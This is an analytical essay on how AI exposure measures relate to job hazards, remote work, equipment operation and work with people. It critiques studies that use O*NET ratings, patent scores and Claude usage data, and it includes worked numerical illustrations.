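These four conditions draw on six of the 16 items in Yu's Dangerous and Dirty groups. The other conditions include walking or running most of the time, handling objects, operating vehicles and working directly with the public. By this classification, 37% of US jobs can be done from home and 63% can't. Only 14% of jobs are in occupations that meet just one condition. The other 49%, more than three quarters of the jobs that can't be done from home, are in occupations that meet at least two. Hazards are seldom the only reason a job can't be done from home, and the most common sole reason is working with the public.

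Occupations that are more exposed to AI also tend to be better suited to remote work. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.77 between LLM exposure and a separate measure of suitability for remote work. Software developers, technical writers and management consultants are at the top of both rankings, while electricians, construction labourers and janitors are at the bottom. Electricians and construction labourers face obvious dangers, but janitors probably rank low mainly because they have to be in the building to clean it.

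The overlap may have a deeper cause than location. Steele and Cruz cite a study by Schubert in which firms that moved further towards remote work during the pandemic later mentioned AI more often in their job advertisements. A 10-percentage-point shift predicted a 0.4-point rise in such mentions. Schubert's explanation is that remote work forces firms to write down knowledge that colleagues used to pass on in person, and to divide work into separate pieces. Both changes also make it easier to hand work to an AI.

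This overlap makes it hard to say which attribute matters. When Lambert and Schindler included both remote work and AI exposure in one model of junior hiring, the estimate for remote work persisted, but the estimate for AI exposure shrank sharply. A study that includes only hazards has a similar problem, because hazards may be a proxy for on-site work. Yu controlled for physical demands but not for suitability for remote work, and adding that control might reduce the remaining coefficients further.

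On-site work can have low AI exposure without being very dangerous. Yu lists 286 occupations, with about 41 million jobs, that have worse conditions and lower exposure than the median. Construction laborers are on the list mainly because of their Dirty score, 2.07 standard deviations above average. Housekeeping cleaners are on it because of their Dull score of 1.18, despite below-average scores for danger and dirt. Hazards could therefore explain low exposure for the laborers but not for the cleaners.

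### Different hazards mark different jobs

An average of eight hazards can hide large differences between them. Radiation and infection are typical hazards in health care, and high places are typical on building sites. The following illustration gives invented standardised ratings for two occupations.

| Dangerous item | Nurse | Roofer |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Disease or infection | 2.5 | −0.7 |
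| High places | −0.8 | 3.0 |
| Hazardous conditions | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Hazardous equipment | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| Minor burns, cuts, bites or stings | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Common protective equipment | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Specialised protective equipment | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| **Average** | **0.55** | **0.55** |

Both occupations get the same score for danger, but a nurse's job includes more records, instructions and explanations that a language model could help with. Across all occupations, the risk of infection might therefore have a weaker negative association with AI exposure than work in high places does. The association could even be positive if enough health care jobs combine a risk of infection with a lot of paperwork.

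Yu gives no coefficients for single items, so these possibilities remain open. The closest test is to remove a few items at a time. The composite coefficient for LLM exposure is −0.350 for the full index, −0.340 without the two items on protective equipment, and −0.343 without the two on outdoor work, so neither pair alone produces the result. But these items are so closely correlated that removing almost any pair can leave the coefficient nearly unchanged, and the test can't show how each item relates to exposure separately.

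Comparing occupations within job families also changes what an item measures. Across all occupations, infection distinguishes hospitals from offices, but in a model like Yu's it mainly distinguishes health care workers who treat patients, such as nurses, from those who don't, such as medical records specialists. Records specialists work with text and are rarely exposed to infection, so the association between infection and AI exposure could well be negative within health care even if it were weak or positive across all occupations.

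Health care is also an exception to the usual link between pay and exposure. According to Dingel and Neiman, only 5% of health care practitioners' jobs can be done from home, compared with 1% of jobs in installation and repair and 97% in law. Yet health care practitioners' jobs often require long training and pay well. This fits Steele and Cruz's finding that health care practice offers the best combination of higher pay and lower AI exposure. Most other highly educated groups can work from home, so health care is one reason to look at physical presence separately from schooling.

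### Pay and physical conditions in Europe

European evidence seems at first to be consistent with Yu's findings. In *How digital technology affects working conditions in globally fragmented production chains*, Parteka, Wolszczak-Derlacz and Nikulin (2024) studied more than 9 million workers in 22 countries. They concluded that working conditions are better in occupations with high exposure to AI and worse in those with high exposure to software or robots. All three exposure scores are Michael Webb's, which are based on patents.

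The conclusion depends on an unusual definition of working conditions:

working conditions = hourly wage × (job quality in the occupation ÷ national average)

Parteka and colleagues measured working conditions by multiplying a worker's hourly wage by the occupation's job quality relative to the national average. If a worker earns $20 an hour in an occupation whose physical environment is 10% better than average, the working conditions are worth $22. They analysed the logarithm of this product, which is the logarithm of the wage plus the logarithm of relative job quality. An exposure score can therefore be correlated with better "working conditions" just because it is correlated with higher pay, even if the workplace itself is worse.

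*The joint impact of global value chains and technological exposure* (Wolszczak-Derlacz, Parteka and Nikulin, 2025) analysed pay and job quality separately. Its index of the physical environment covers conditions such as vibration, noise and temperature, with higher values indicating a better environment.

| Patent score | Pay and physical environment combined (2024) | Physical environment alone (2025) | Pay alone (2025) |
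|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.004 | −0.004 | 0.004 |
| Software | −0.004 | −0.003 | −0.002 |
| Robots | −0.009 | −0.007 | −0.007 |

Only the signs can be compared across columns, not the sizes, because the 2025 model for the physical environment uses a different scale. In the combined measure, an AI score that is 10 points higher (out of 100) goes with conditions worth about 4% more. With pay removed, higher AI exposure goes with a worse physical environment. Parteka and colleagues' 2024 charts also show a negative simple correlation between AI exposure and the physical environment.

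Yu cites the 2024 European study as a precedent for the finding that exposed occupations have better conditions. The study supports that finding for pay and conditions together, but for physical conditions alone it finds the opposite. This is probably in large part because it uses Webb's AI score, which, unlike AIOE and LLM exposure, is almost unrelated to how manual the work is. Its models also compare workers with the same education and a similar broad skill level, which removes much of the contrast between offices and building sites. But these controls can't fully explain the difference, because the simple correlation without them is also the opposite of Yu's.

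### Danger as a reason to automate

Some researchers have assumed that hazards make a job more likely to be automated. Islam and Shaon (2020), in *If the Prospect of Some Occupations Are Stagnating with Technological Advancement?*, argued that robots will certainly take over jobs that endanger people as soon as the technology is good enough. Four of the 45 O*NET attributes they selected for 966 occupations describe hazards, such as contaminants and extreme temperatures. The other 41 describe either routine work or skills that are hard for machines, such as negotiation.

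A factor analysis, which finds groups of attributes that rise and fall together, reduced the 45 attributes to seven factors. One factor combined hazards with manual dexterity and depth perception, further evidence that danger and skilled handling tend to occur in the same jobs. Islam and Shaon then classed an occupation as susceptible if it was in the top fifth on this hazard factor or the bottom fifth on problem-solving. To allow for skills that might protect a job, they also grouped the occupations by all seven factors and labelled three of the groups vulnerable. One of these groups contains roofers, miners and firefighters, but also airline pilots and industrial safety engineers.

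This method builds in a positive association between hazards and vulnerability, so the association isn't evidence that hazardous jobs are easier to automate. Islam and Shaon also compared their classification with US employment from 2010 to 2018. Jobs in the vulnerable occupations grew by a little over 1%, compared with almost 2.4% in the others. Among the vulnerable occupations, employment fell by 1.8% in those they considered more exposed to AI and machine learning. It grew in many of those that depend on dexterity or other work suited to robots, including truck drivers and firefighters, two of the more dangerous jobs on the list. Employment is an imperfect test, because the number of firefighters depends on public budgets as well as technology. But the results gave little support to the idea that danger had made jobs vulnerable by 2018.

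Danger gives employers a reason to automate a job, and workers may want this too. Assembly workers in a study that Yu cites valued some of the physical and social parts of their jobs but wanted relief from safety problems and rushing. Exposure scores, however, measure whether a machine could do the work, and places that are dangerous for people are often difficult for machines too. A burning building, for example, is hot, dark and full of unexpected obstacles. After seeing the employment figures, Islam and Shaon similarly concluded that robots could so far replace people only in controlled environments. Their example was the warehouse, where the number of helpers had fallen steeply.

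## Controlling machines, vehicles and equipment

An operator in a power station's control room handles few objects and spends much of the job reading numbers and deciding how to respond, which sounds more like office work than roofing. Yet measures built around language models give low exposure to jobs that control equipment, while Michael Webb's score, built from AI patents, puts some of them at the very top.

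O*NET divides equipment work among several items, and studies of exposure seldom use all of them.

| Kind of work | O*NET item | Part of O*NET |
|---|---|---|
| Running a machine or process | Controlling machines and processes | Work activity |
| Running equipment of any kind | Operation and control | Skill |
| Driving or steering | Operating vehicles, mechanised devices or equipment | Work activity |
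| Watching gauges and dials | Operations monitoring | Skill |
| Finding the cause of a fault | Troubleshooting | Skill |
| Fixing equipment | Repairing mechanical equipment; repairing electrical equipment | Work activities |

Workers who control equipment often also monitor it and diagnose its faults. For example, an operator at a water treatment plant opens valves, reads meters and works out why a pump has stopped. Driving is rated as a separate work activity but not as a separate skill, so a study that uses only the skill ratings can't distinguish truck drivers from people who run lathes.

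### Equipment skills and the use of Claude

In *The AI Skills Shift*, Jadhav and Danve correlate each of O*NET's 35 skills with Claude use, and operation and control has the most negative correlation.

| Skill | Correlation with exposure |
|---|---|
| Operation and control | −0.456 |
| Operations monitoring | −0.404 |
| Troubleshooting | −0.397 |
| Writing | 0.369 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.372 |
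| Programming | 0.455 |

Squaring −0.456 gives 0.21, so operation and control by itself accounts for about a fifth of the variation in exposure.

The exposure scores come from the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's published data on how people use Claude. They appear to be the observed exposure scores, because data entry keyers score 67% in both sets. The median occupation scores zero, and only 67 of 756 occupations score above 0.30. Computer programmers score highest at 0.745, followed by customer service representatives at 0.701. The negative correlations therefore arise mostly because the few occupations with heavy Claude use involve little equipment. They are much weaker evidence about differences among equipment jobs, many of which probably score zero.

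A correlation with AI use is also different from a correlation with what AI can do. If a neural network adjusts the turbines in a power station, the task doesn't appear in Anthropic's data because nobody brings it to Claude. Anthropic's feasibility test and its threshold of 100 uses also lower some scores. The threshold is a raw count, so it may lower the scores of tasks in small occupations such as dredge operation, where few people could ask Claude about them.

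Jadhav and Danve tried to measure capability separately. They gave four language models 263 text-based tasks covering all 35 skills and scored the answers from 0 to 100. Technical skills, which include the equipment skills, had the highest average of the seven skill categories, at 62.1, though programming pulls that average up with a score of 71.8. Across the 35 skills, the correlation between a skill's benchmark score and its correlation with exposure was −0.196, too weak to distinguish from chance. On this evidence, language models can discuss a faulty boiler about as well as they can handle many office skills, even though boiler operators' jobs have little observed exposure.

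The benchmark is a poor test, though. Its scoring formula rewards long, well-structured answers and doesn't check whether they are correct. Hard tasks scored higher on average than easy ones (61.0 against 53.2), which Jadhav and Danve attribute to longer answers. The benchmark also tested some technical skills with only three tasks. Better evidence comes from Mertens and colleagues, whose raters accepted AI answers to written tasks most often in installation and repair.

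Troubleshooting is probably the equipment skill for which the gap between how much AI is used and what it can do matters most. A mechanic can describe a noise, an error code and a recent repair in a few sentences, and a language model can suggest causes, though a person with tools still has to do the repair, such as replacing a bearing. The data on use are thin. Steele and Cruz had no figure for ChatGPT's use in repairing electrical equipment, so they substituted the figure for mechanical equipment.

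### Webb's three patent scores

Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, gave every occupation three scores, one each for AI, software and robots. The method is the same for all three:

1. Search a patent database for titles and abstracts that contain certain keywords.
2. Use a parsing program to extract each verb and its object from the titles. "Method for diagnosing diseases" gives the pair (diagnose, disease).
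3. Group the nouns into broader concepts, so that a patent about mammals can match a task about animals.
4. Calculate each pair's share of all the pairs from that technology's patents.
5. Extract pairs from O*NET's task statements in the same way, give each pair its share from step 4, and average the shares over the occupation. Tasks that are more frequent, important and relevant get more weight.

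| Technology | Keywords | Patents | Pairs | Examples involving equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Six phrases, such as "neural network" and "reinforcement learning" | 16,485 | 8,264 | Control a turbine; predict a fault |
| Software | "Software", "computer" or "program", without words such as "chip" or "circuit" | 1,371,026 | 711,214 | Control a motor; detect a fault |
| Robots | "Robot" | 114,496 | 54,238 | Control an arm; drive a wheel |

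Webb illustrates the scoring with precision agriculture technicians, who use sensors and satellite positioning to manage crops. One of their tasks is to find areas that need pesticide by analysing geospatial data to determine how insects are moving. The parser extracts three pairs from this task: (analyse, data), (identify, area) and (determine, movement). Pairs like (analyse, data) make up 0.469% of all pairs from AI patents, or about 39 of the 8,264, so that pair scores 0.469. The other two score 0.234 and 0.502, respectively.

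Another task is to install, calibrate or maintain sensors and mechanical controls. It yields a single pair, (maintain, sensor), which scores zero. The insect task has a weight of 0.038 and the sensor task 0.045. If the job consisted of these two tasks alone, its AI score would be:

(0.038 × (0.234 + 0.469 + 0.502) + 0.045 × 0) / (0.038 × 3 + 0.045 × 1) = 0.29

The denominator depends on the number of pairs as well as the weights, so a task with three pairs affects the score more than a task with one. In this job, interpreting the equipment's data raises the score and looking after the equipment lowers it.

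The matching can also be crude. In the sensor task, the parser picked up "maintain" but missed "install" and "calibrate". *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes more generally that verb-noun pairs can miss context and shades of meaning. Webb found an example when he compared his scores with a detailed study of lawyers. That study predicted that automation would strongly affect document review, but the pair (review, document) had an AI score of zero because inventors had given the relevant patents titles such as "providing electronic discovery". The AI scores also depend on small numbers, since a pair with a share of 0.05% represents only about four pairs in the patent titles.

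### Why treatment plant operators come top

On Webb's AI score, gas and power plant operators and power dispatchers are among the most exposed occupations, and utilities are the most exposed industry. Steele and Cruz, using a 2020 version of the scores, list wastewater treatment operators as the most exposed occupation. The highest score in their data is 1.49, about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean.

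"Control" is among the eight most common verbs in patent titles for each of AI, software and robots, which is one reason equipment work scores high. Webb also related his scores to five composite measures of routine and non-routine work across 961 occupations. Occupations with more non-routine manual work tend to have higher scores for all three technologies. Webb attributes this to the control of equipment, which all three can do to some extent.

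That explanation is plausible, but the composite can't confirm it because it combines operating vehicles and equipment with manual dexterity, spatial orientation and time spent handling objects, any of which might contribute. Webb puts controlling machines and processes in a different composite, for routine manual work, along with machine-set pace and repetitive motions. His published results therefore give no separate coefficient for machines or vehicles. The five composites together explain 38.2% of the variation in the robot score but only 14.7% in the AI score.

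Webb's reasons for expecting AI to suit some tasks better than others apply well to a water treatment plant. A learning algorithm needs data, a measurable goal, and some way to act. Plants record flow, pressure and chemical levels continuously. Operators can easily check whether the water meets its standard, whereas success in leading a team is hard to define. Many valves and pumps already respond to electronic commands. Engineers can also simulate an industrial process, so an algorithm can learn by trial and error without putting a real plant at risk.

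Measures built for language models ignore most of these advantages. A chatbot has no connection to the plant's sensors or valves, so these measures count an operator as exposed mainly through reports, calculations and procedures. Steele and Cruz add that inventors readily patent hardware, but many products built on language models are hard to patent. The patents also predate ChatGPT. Lawyers' writing, document drafting and advice to clients all score zero for AI in Webb's comparison, although legal work ranks near the top on AIOE.

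The two kinds of measure disagree about treatment plants because they cover different machines. The patent score is better evidence that engineers have tried to automate process control. Installation may lag because, as Webb points out, connecting an algorithm to physical equipment or old software can be expensive, and safety rules may restrict what the algorithm can control.

### Watching a boiler and analysing a spreadsheet

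Similar verbs can describe work with very different exposure. Gao and Huang's diagnosis class grouped work on equipment such as boilers with work on data such as accounts, because people "inspect", "examine" and "review" both. When the class is split into three, activities that monitor physical equipment average 0.031 on their automation index and those that analyse data average 0.604. This gap is larger than the one separating planning and design from physical work with tools, the two extremes of the original grouping.

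A single score for "diagnosis" would thus hide most of the important differences between jobs and mislead anyone who judged a job by the verbs in its description. A building technician who checks a heating system and an analyst who checks sales figures both look for readings that seem wrong. The analyst's readings are already in a file, but the technician may have to find the right pipe, listen to it and feel whether it is hot.

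Some of the gap probably comes from risk rather than capability, since Gao and Huang's index rules out automation when a mistake would be too serious. An activity can score only 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 1, so about nine in ten of the monitoring activities must score zero for the average to be 0.031. Monitoring equipment ranks below both data analysis and physical work with tools on this index, but it ranks between them on GPT-4's ratings and AIOE, which have no such rule.

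This helps reconcile the 0.031 with the high patent scores of plant operators. Software may be able to read a pressure gauge and predict a fault, but the plant's owner may still want a person on duty in case the software is wrong. How much monitoring is left for people also depends on how the plant collects its readings. If a company replaces dials with networked sensors, part of a technician's round becomes data analysis, and O*NET's description of the job may take years to reflect the change.

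### Driverless cars as a test case

In 2003, Autor and colleagues used driving through city traffic as their example of non-routine work. Learning algorithms have since reduced the need to write down every rule, because they infer what to do from data. Webb describes self-driving cars as a mixture of such algorithms and conventional software.

Driving gets a low score for exposure to large language models (LLMs) because a chatbot can't steer a vehicle. Suppose a taxi driver has ten equally important tasks. Eight are physical, and a chatbot could halve the time needed for the other two, answering messages and writing receipts. The job's LLM exposure is then 0.20. If a driverless car took over all the driving, the score would still be 0.20, because the raters considered only language models and software built on them.

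Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Assuming, for illustration, that a full-time driver gives 100 rides a week, that is the work of about 5,000 drivers. These rides show that AI can do the central task of an occupation with a low exposure score for paying customers. But 5,000 is small compared with the number of Americans who drive for a living, and we can't tell from the ride count how many drivers have lost work, since some passengers might otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home.

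Success with taxis does not automatically carry over to other driving jobs. Fortune also reports that California barred Waymo's cars from freeways that month after several entered a section closed for construction, and that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Long-distance trucking depends on freeways. Truck drivers may also secure loads and inspect their vehicles, and bus drivers help passengers, so a self-driving vehicle would do only part of either job.

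A low score for exposure to language models is reasonable evidence that chatbots can't do much of a driver's job, but not that the driver is safe from automation. Sartor and colleagues, who measure exposure to robotics, rank heavy truck drivers seventh among 774 occupations and put bus drivers and airline pilots in the top 20. High exposure to another technology also doesn't determine whether a driver will be better or worse off. Steele and Cruz cite the argument that satellite navigation opened driving work to people without expert knowledge of the streets, which helped new drivers but meant more competition for experienced ones.

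Some equipment work can be automated with little or no AI. Garg and colleagues classify automatable tasks by the technology that would do them, and treat physical execution by machines as a separate category. This category accounts for roughly 5% of automatable tasks in low-income countries and 25% in high-income ones, and AI is central to it less often than to work such as transforming information. An employer may also redesign the process so that neither a person nor a robot has to do the original task. Webb gives the example of replacing a railway ticket inspector with a ticket barrier rather than a robot that can walk through a train.

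## Coordinating, persuading, teaching and caring for people

Occupations that involve a lot of work with people are more exposed to AI than others on some measures and less exposed on others. One reason is that work with people includes very different activities, which O*NET rates separately.

| Kind of work | O*NET item | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating | Coordinating others' work; guiding and directing subordinates | A site manager gets the electricians to finish before the plasterers arrive |
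| Negotiating | Resolving conflicts and negotiating | A buyer and a supplier settle a price |
| Selling | Selling or influencing others | A telemarketer reads a script to strangers |
| Advising | Providing consultation and advice | An accountant explains how to set up a company |
| Teaching | Training and teaching others | A tutor helps a pupil with fractions |
| Caring | Assisting and caring for others | An aide helps a patient out of bed |
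| Meeting in person | Face-to-face discussions (a work context) | Any of the above, in the same room |

Some of the most exposed occupations consist almost entirely of talking to people. In Steele and Cruz's comparison, telemarketers are in the top two on both Frey and Osborne's score and GPT-4's ratings of how fully a language model could automate a job's tasks. Frey and Osborne counted persuasion as an obstacle to automation, but a telemarketer with a script needs little skill at it. Genetic counsellors, whose work includes explaining inherited risks to worried patients, are the most exposed occupation on AIOE.

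The last item in the table describes how people meet rather than what they do together. Some measures, such as the International Monetary Fund's adjusted AIOE, are designed to give lower exposure scores to jobs with a lot of face-to-face contact.

### Interpersonal skill, older automation and AI

*The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (Fan, 2025) compares interpersonal skill with exposure to two kinds of technology. Fan asked the language model GPT-4o two yes-or-no questions about each of some 19,200 O*NET tasks: whether AI such as GPT-4 could do the task without human intervention, and whether robots, machines and computers without AI could. An occupation's exposure to each technology is the share of its tasks that got a yes. This test is stricter than LLM exposure, which also counts tasks that AI only speeds up. About a third of tasks got a yes for AI, and a similar number did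 for older automation.

Fan measured skills by reducing 218 O*NET ratings to three indices, for cognitive, manual and interpersonal skill, which together capture 58% of the variation between occupations. To define the indices, he let three of the ratings count towards only one index each: mathematics towards the cognitive index, mechanical knowledge towards the manual index, and social perceptiveness (noticing how others react and why) towards the interpersonal index.

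Occupations that need more interpersonal skill tend to be less exposed to older automation and more exposed to AI, but AI exposure varies widely among occupations that need similar amounts of it. Fan shows both relationships in charts and gives no coefficients. His example occupations illustrate the variation. The interpersonal column shows interpersonal skill as a share of everything the job requires.

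| Occupation | Interpersonal share | Exposure to AI | Exposure to older automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed practical nurses | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Chief executives and administrators | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Economists and market researchers | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Electrical engineers | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| Sewing machine operators | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.51 |

Across these five jobs, interpersonal skill has almost no correlation with AI exposure and a correlation of −0.27 with exposure to older automation. The jobs show why the relationship is weak for AI. Nurses and executives both need a lot of interpersonal skill and have low AI exposure, while economists need somewhat less and have the highest exposure of the five. A hand-picked sample this small can't establish the relationship for the whole economy.

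The positive association with AI may also partly reflect how much these jobs use language. Fan's restrictions exclude mathematics from the interpersonal index, but not speaking, reading or writing, which are common in jobs that deal with people. The ratings are also open to question. GPT-4o's ratings imply that machines without AI could do 47% of a practical nurse's tasks unaided, which seems far too high for a job with so much bedside care.

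A similar method can produce a correlation with the opposite sign. Colombo, Mercorio and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Terminator Economy*, had three small open language models rate every O*NET task from 1 to 5 for how well a combination of language models, image processing and robots could do it. They kept the most common of the three ratings, or the lowest if all three differed. The resulting exposure score correlates negatively with social skills but positively with management skills.

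Two of their examples, both from the job of administrative services manager, suggest why. Directing or coordinating a support department got a 4, and teaching procedures to staff got a 2. One model's justification for its 4 was that robots can sort mail, image software can read documents and language models can draw up schedules. Most of that is the department's work rather than the manager's. A rating for "coordination" can therefore be high because the people being coordinated do exposed work.

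Investors' expectations of AI also differ between kinds of work with people. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) infers AI exposure from stock returns. This measure is positive for social skills and for non-routine interactive work, such as persuasion, instruction and coordination, but negative for service tasks and for health care occupations. A positive value suggests that investors expect these skills to benefit from AI, and is not evidence that AI can do the work itself.

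### How people use AI for work with others

The differences among these activities are clearer in usage records. Steele and Cruz found that people use Claude heavily for advising and teaching, but seldom use either Claude or ChatGPT for directing, negotiating, caring, building relationships, developing teams or coordinating others' work. Advising and teaching are also among the few activities for which people use Claude more for augmentation than for automation. Steele and Cruz suggest that advisers and teachers may be using Claude to prepare more quickly, which would leave more time for the people they serve.

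That reading depends on whether the users are teachers or pupils. Anthropic classes a request for an explanation as "learning", which counts as augmentation because the user stays in charge. Suppose that 30 of 100 algebra requests come from teachers who want a finished worksheet and 70 come from pupils who want an explanation. The worksheets count as automation, so the activity looks 70% augmented. But Claude helped teachers only with the 30 worksheets, and in the other 70 requests it did what a tutor would do.

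Both kinds of request are common. Anthropic later found that 20% of Claude conversations about coursework produce an explanation and 11% produce educational material. According to *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, tutoring students who need extra help and improving software are the two most frequent detailed activities in Anthropic's data. The high share of augmentation in teaching is therefore weak evidence that AI mainly assists teachers. This weakness also casts some doubt on Steele and Cruz's decision to halve the assumed exposure of many teaching and counselling tasks because people mostly "augment" them.

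The low figures for coordinating and negotiating also have problems. Steele and Cruz had no ChatGPT figure for coordinating work or building teams, so they used the one for guiding subordinates. The figures may also miss some use because of how requests are classified. A manager's request for help with a difficult message to an employee probably counts as writing, although its purpose is to direct someone.

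At the level of single tasks, social demands don't predict use at all. *What Work is AI Actually Doing?* (2025) had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro rate about 3,500 O*NET tasks on 35 characteristics, five of them social:

- how often the task involves communicating with others
- how complex the communication is
- how far the worker has to manage emotions
- how much collaboration the task needs
- how much it depends on reading social cues

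All five had correlations close to zero with a task's share of Claude conversations. The strongest correlation among the 35 characteristics was 0.17, for generating ideas.

A correlation near zero doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that social skill remains a human advantage, because heavy use for tutoring and light use for negotiating could cancel out. The sample also includes only tasks with some recorded use. If the many tasks that nobody brings to Claude include most hands-on care, the correlation across all tasks could well be negative.

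### Coordination and writing in one job

People rarely ask AI to negotiate or coordinate, but jobs that require these skills often have high exposure. *The AI Skills Shift* finds that persuasion and negotiation are more important in occupations with higher observed exposure. The importance of active listening has a correlation of 0.34 with observed exposure, nearly as high as that of writing.

The likely explanation is that these jobs also involve a lot of reading, writing and planning. For example, a programme manager might spend 30% of her time coordinating people, 60% on reports, emails and plans, and 10% on site visits. If AI could do or speed up 80% of the reports, emails and plans and nothing else, her job's exposure would be 0.8 × 0.60, or 0.48, and none of it would come from coordination. The table applies the same calculation to other jobs. All the numbers are illustrative.

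| Job | Coordinating people | Reading, writing, planning | Physical and on-site work | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme manager | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.48 |
| Office team leader | 25% | 70% | 5% | 0.56 |
| Machine operator | 5% | 15% | 80% | 0.12 |
| Cleaner | 5% | 5% | 90% | 0.04 |

The correlation between coordination and exposure across these four jobs is 0.95, even though AI does no coordinating in any of them. It arises because the jobs with more coordination also have more paperwork. The result depends heavily on which occupations are in the sample: if we add a payroll clerk, who spends 5% of the time coordinating and 85% on text and figures, the correlation drops to 0.45.

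With the same numbers, if the programme manager spends 10 percentage points more of her time coordinating and 10 points less writing, her exposure falls from 0.48 to 0.40. If the extra time comes out of site visits, her exposure stays at 0.48. More coordination never raises her exposure, even though coordination and exposure have a strong positive correlation across jobs. A regression that held the share of text work fixed would give coordination a coefficient of zero.

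Real managers seem to fit this example. In a survey that Anthropic launched in April 2026 and linked to usage records, 23% of about 9,700 respondents worked in management, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic attributes this gap to managers using Claude for things other than managing. The respondents were regular Claude users, so other managers may rely on it less.

*What Work is AI Actually Doing?* reports a similar pattern. It sorts tasks into three groups, and the group with the highest average use of Claude also has the highest social rating (7.1 out of 10). But that group rates highest for mental effort, creativity and complexity too, and these qualities may explain why people use Claude for its tasks.

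### What workers want to hand over

Usage data can't reveal what workers would like AI to do. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked them directly. Between January and May 2025, 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations rated tasks from their own jobs, 844 in all. They rated how much they wanted AI to do each task for them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely), and how much human involvement the task would need. For the second question, Shao and colleagues devised a Human Agency Scale:

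- **H1:** AI does the task entirely by itself.
- **H2:** AI needs a little human input to do its best.
- **H3:** the person and the AI are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- **H4:** AI needs human input to complete the task.
- **H5:** AI can't function without continuous human involvement.

Fifty-two AI researchers and practitioners also rated what AI agents could already do, using the same scales. The study covers only tasks that people can do on a computer, so it leaves out bedside care and most classroom teaching.

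Workers were on balance in favour of automating 46.1% of the tasks. The most common reason, given in 69% of favourable responses, was to free up time for more valuable work. Tasks that involve contact with people ranked among both those workers most wanted to automate and those they least wanted to. Scheduling appointments with clients ranked highest, with an average rating of 5.00 from tax preparers. Court clerks rated telling people when to appear in court 4.33. But ticket agents rated tracing customers' lost baggage only 1.50 and contacting customers about changes to their travel 1.67, and logistics analysts rated contacting possible suppliers 1.50.

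The difference may arise because an appointment has a simple right answer, while a passenger with a lost suitcase may be upset and need someone to take responsibility. But Shao and colleagues don't report reasons for individual tasks. The averages also come from few people, since the survey collected about 7,000 ratings, or about eight at most for a typical task.

For 47.5% of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts considered necessary, and the two groups agreed on 26.9%. The experts rated most of a travel agent's tasks H1, for example, while travel agents preferred H2. Public relations specialists, by contrast, mostly chose H3 for work that the experts thought needed H4.

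Workers and experts both associated tasks at H5 with interpersonal communication, and the experts also associated them with specialist knowledge. The survey may have strengthened the link with interpersonal communication by asking workers to think about the interpersonal side of a task just before they rated how much human involvement it needed.

Shao and colleagues also ranked 27 of O*NET's general activities by how much human involvement the experts thought necessary, and again by the average wage of jobs that involve them. They infer from the differences between the two rankings that valuable skills may be shifting from handling information to dealing with people. The table lists the activities that most clearly involve other people, with 1 as the highest rank.

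| Activity | Rank by human involvement | Rank by wage | Tasks rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and teaching others | 2 | 21 | 4 |
| Guiding and directing subordinates | 6 | 4 | 49 |
| Communicating with colleagues | 8 | 12 | 35 |
| Advising others | 9 | 9 | 56 |
| Assisting and caring for others | 14 | 26 | 7 |
| Selling or influencing others | 18 | 16 | 8 |
| Working directly with the public | 25 | 24 | 8 |
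| Building relationships | 27 | 19 | 1 |

The interpersonal activities are spread across almost the whole ranking. Teaching and caring rank much higher for human involvement than for pay, which supports the idea of a shift, but those two results are based on 11 tasks. Directing, advising and selling, which are based on 113 tasks, rank about the same or slightly lower for human involvement than for pay. Building relationships comes last, but its position means almost nothing because it is based on a single task. The ranking doesn't include coordinating others' work or negotiating.

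### Is social skill an obstacle to automation?

The need to deal with people may be an obstacle to AI because it calls for tacit skill and trust. A good negotiator notices hesitation and a good teacher sees that a pupil is only pretending to follow, but neither could write down all the rules they use. Trust builds up over time between particular people. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) finds that the tasks people rate as less exposed to AI tend to involve emotional awareness, meeting in person and building relationships, such as counselling students whose academic and personal problems are intertwined, or making a sales offer without damaging a relationship.

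Experienced workers make a similar argument. When asked in Anthropic's survey what AI would never be able to do, respondents often named building trust and managing people, especially those who had worked for 15 years or more. Experienced workers know the work well, but they also have a reason to believe their experience is hard to replace.

Workers object to AI more often because they doubt its reliability than because it lacks human qualities. About 28% of Shao and colleagues' participants expressed some fear or negative feeling about using AI in their daily work. Of these, 45% doubted its accuracy or capability, and 16% mentioned its lack of human qualities. Better models could reduce doubts about accuracy and capability more easily than concerns about the lack of human qualities.

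Test results provide little support for the argument that working with people is an obstacle to AI. In the benchmark in *The AI Skills Shift*, language models got their lowest score on active listening, at 42 out of 100, and scored only 52 on social perceptiveness. But the benchmark rewards long answers, while good listeners often reply briefly, and its tasks are written, so they don't test how well a model reads a voice or face.

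Customer service representatives have the second-highest observed exposure of any occupation, even though they deal with people all day and often have to calm them down. This is evidence against the idea that working with people keeps exposure low. Many of their conversations are about a limited set of problems, take place by text or telephone, and end when the problem is solved. The customer may never speak to the same representative again, so they have little relationship to maintain.

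Customer service work can be highly exposed to AI even when people still handle the calls. Steele and Cruz cite a 2023 study of about 5,000 call-centre workers in which AI suggested what to say. The workers resolved 14% more problems per hour, and the less skilled gained most. If the number of calls had stayed the same, the centre could have handled them with about 12% fewer hours (1 − 1/1.14). AI evidently supplied some of what skilled representatives know about talking to customers, which casts doubt on the idea that such knowledge can't be put into words.

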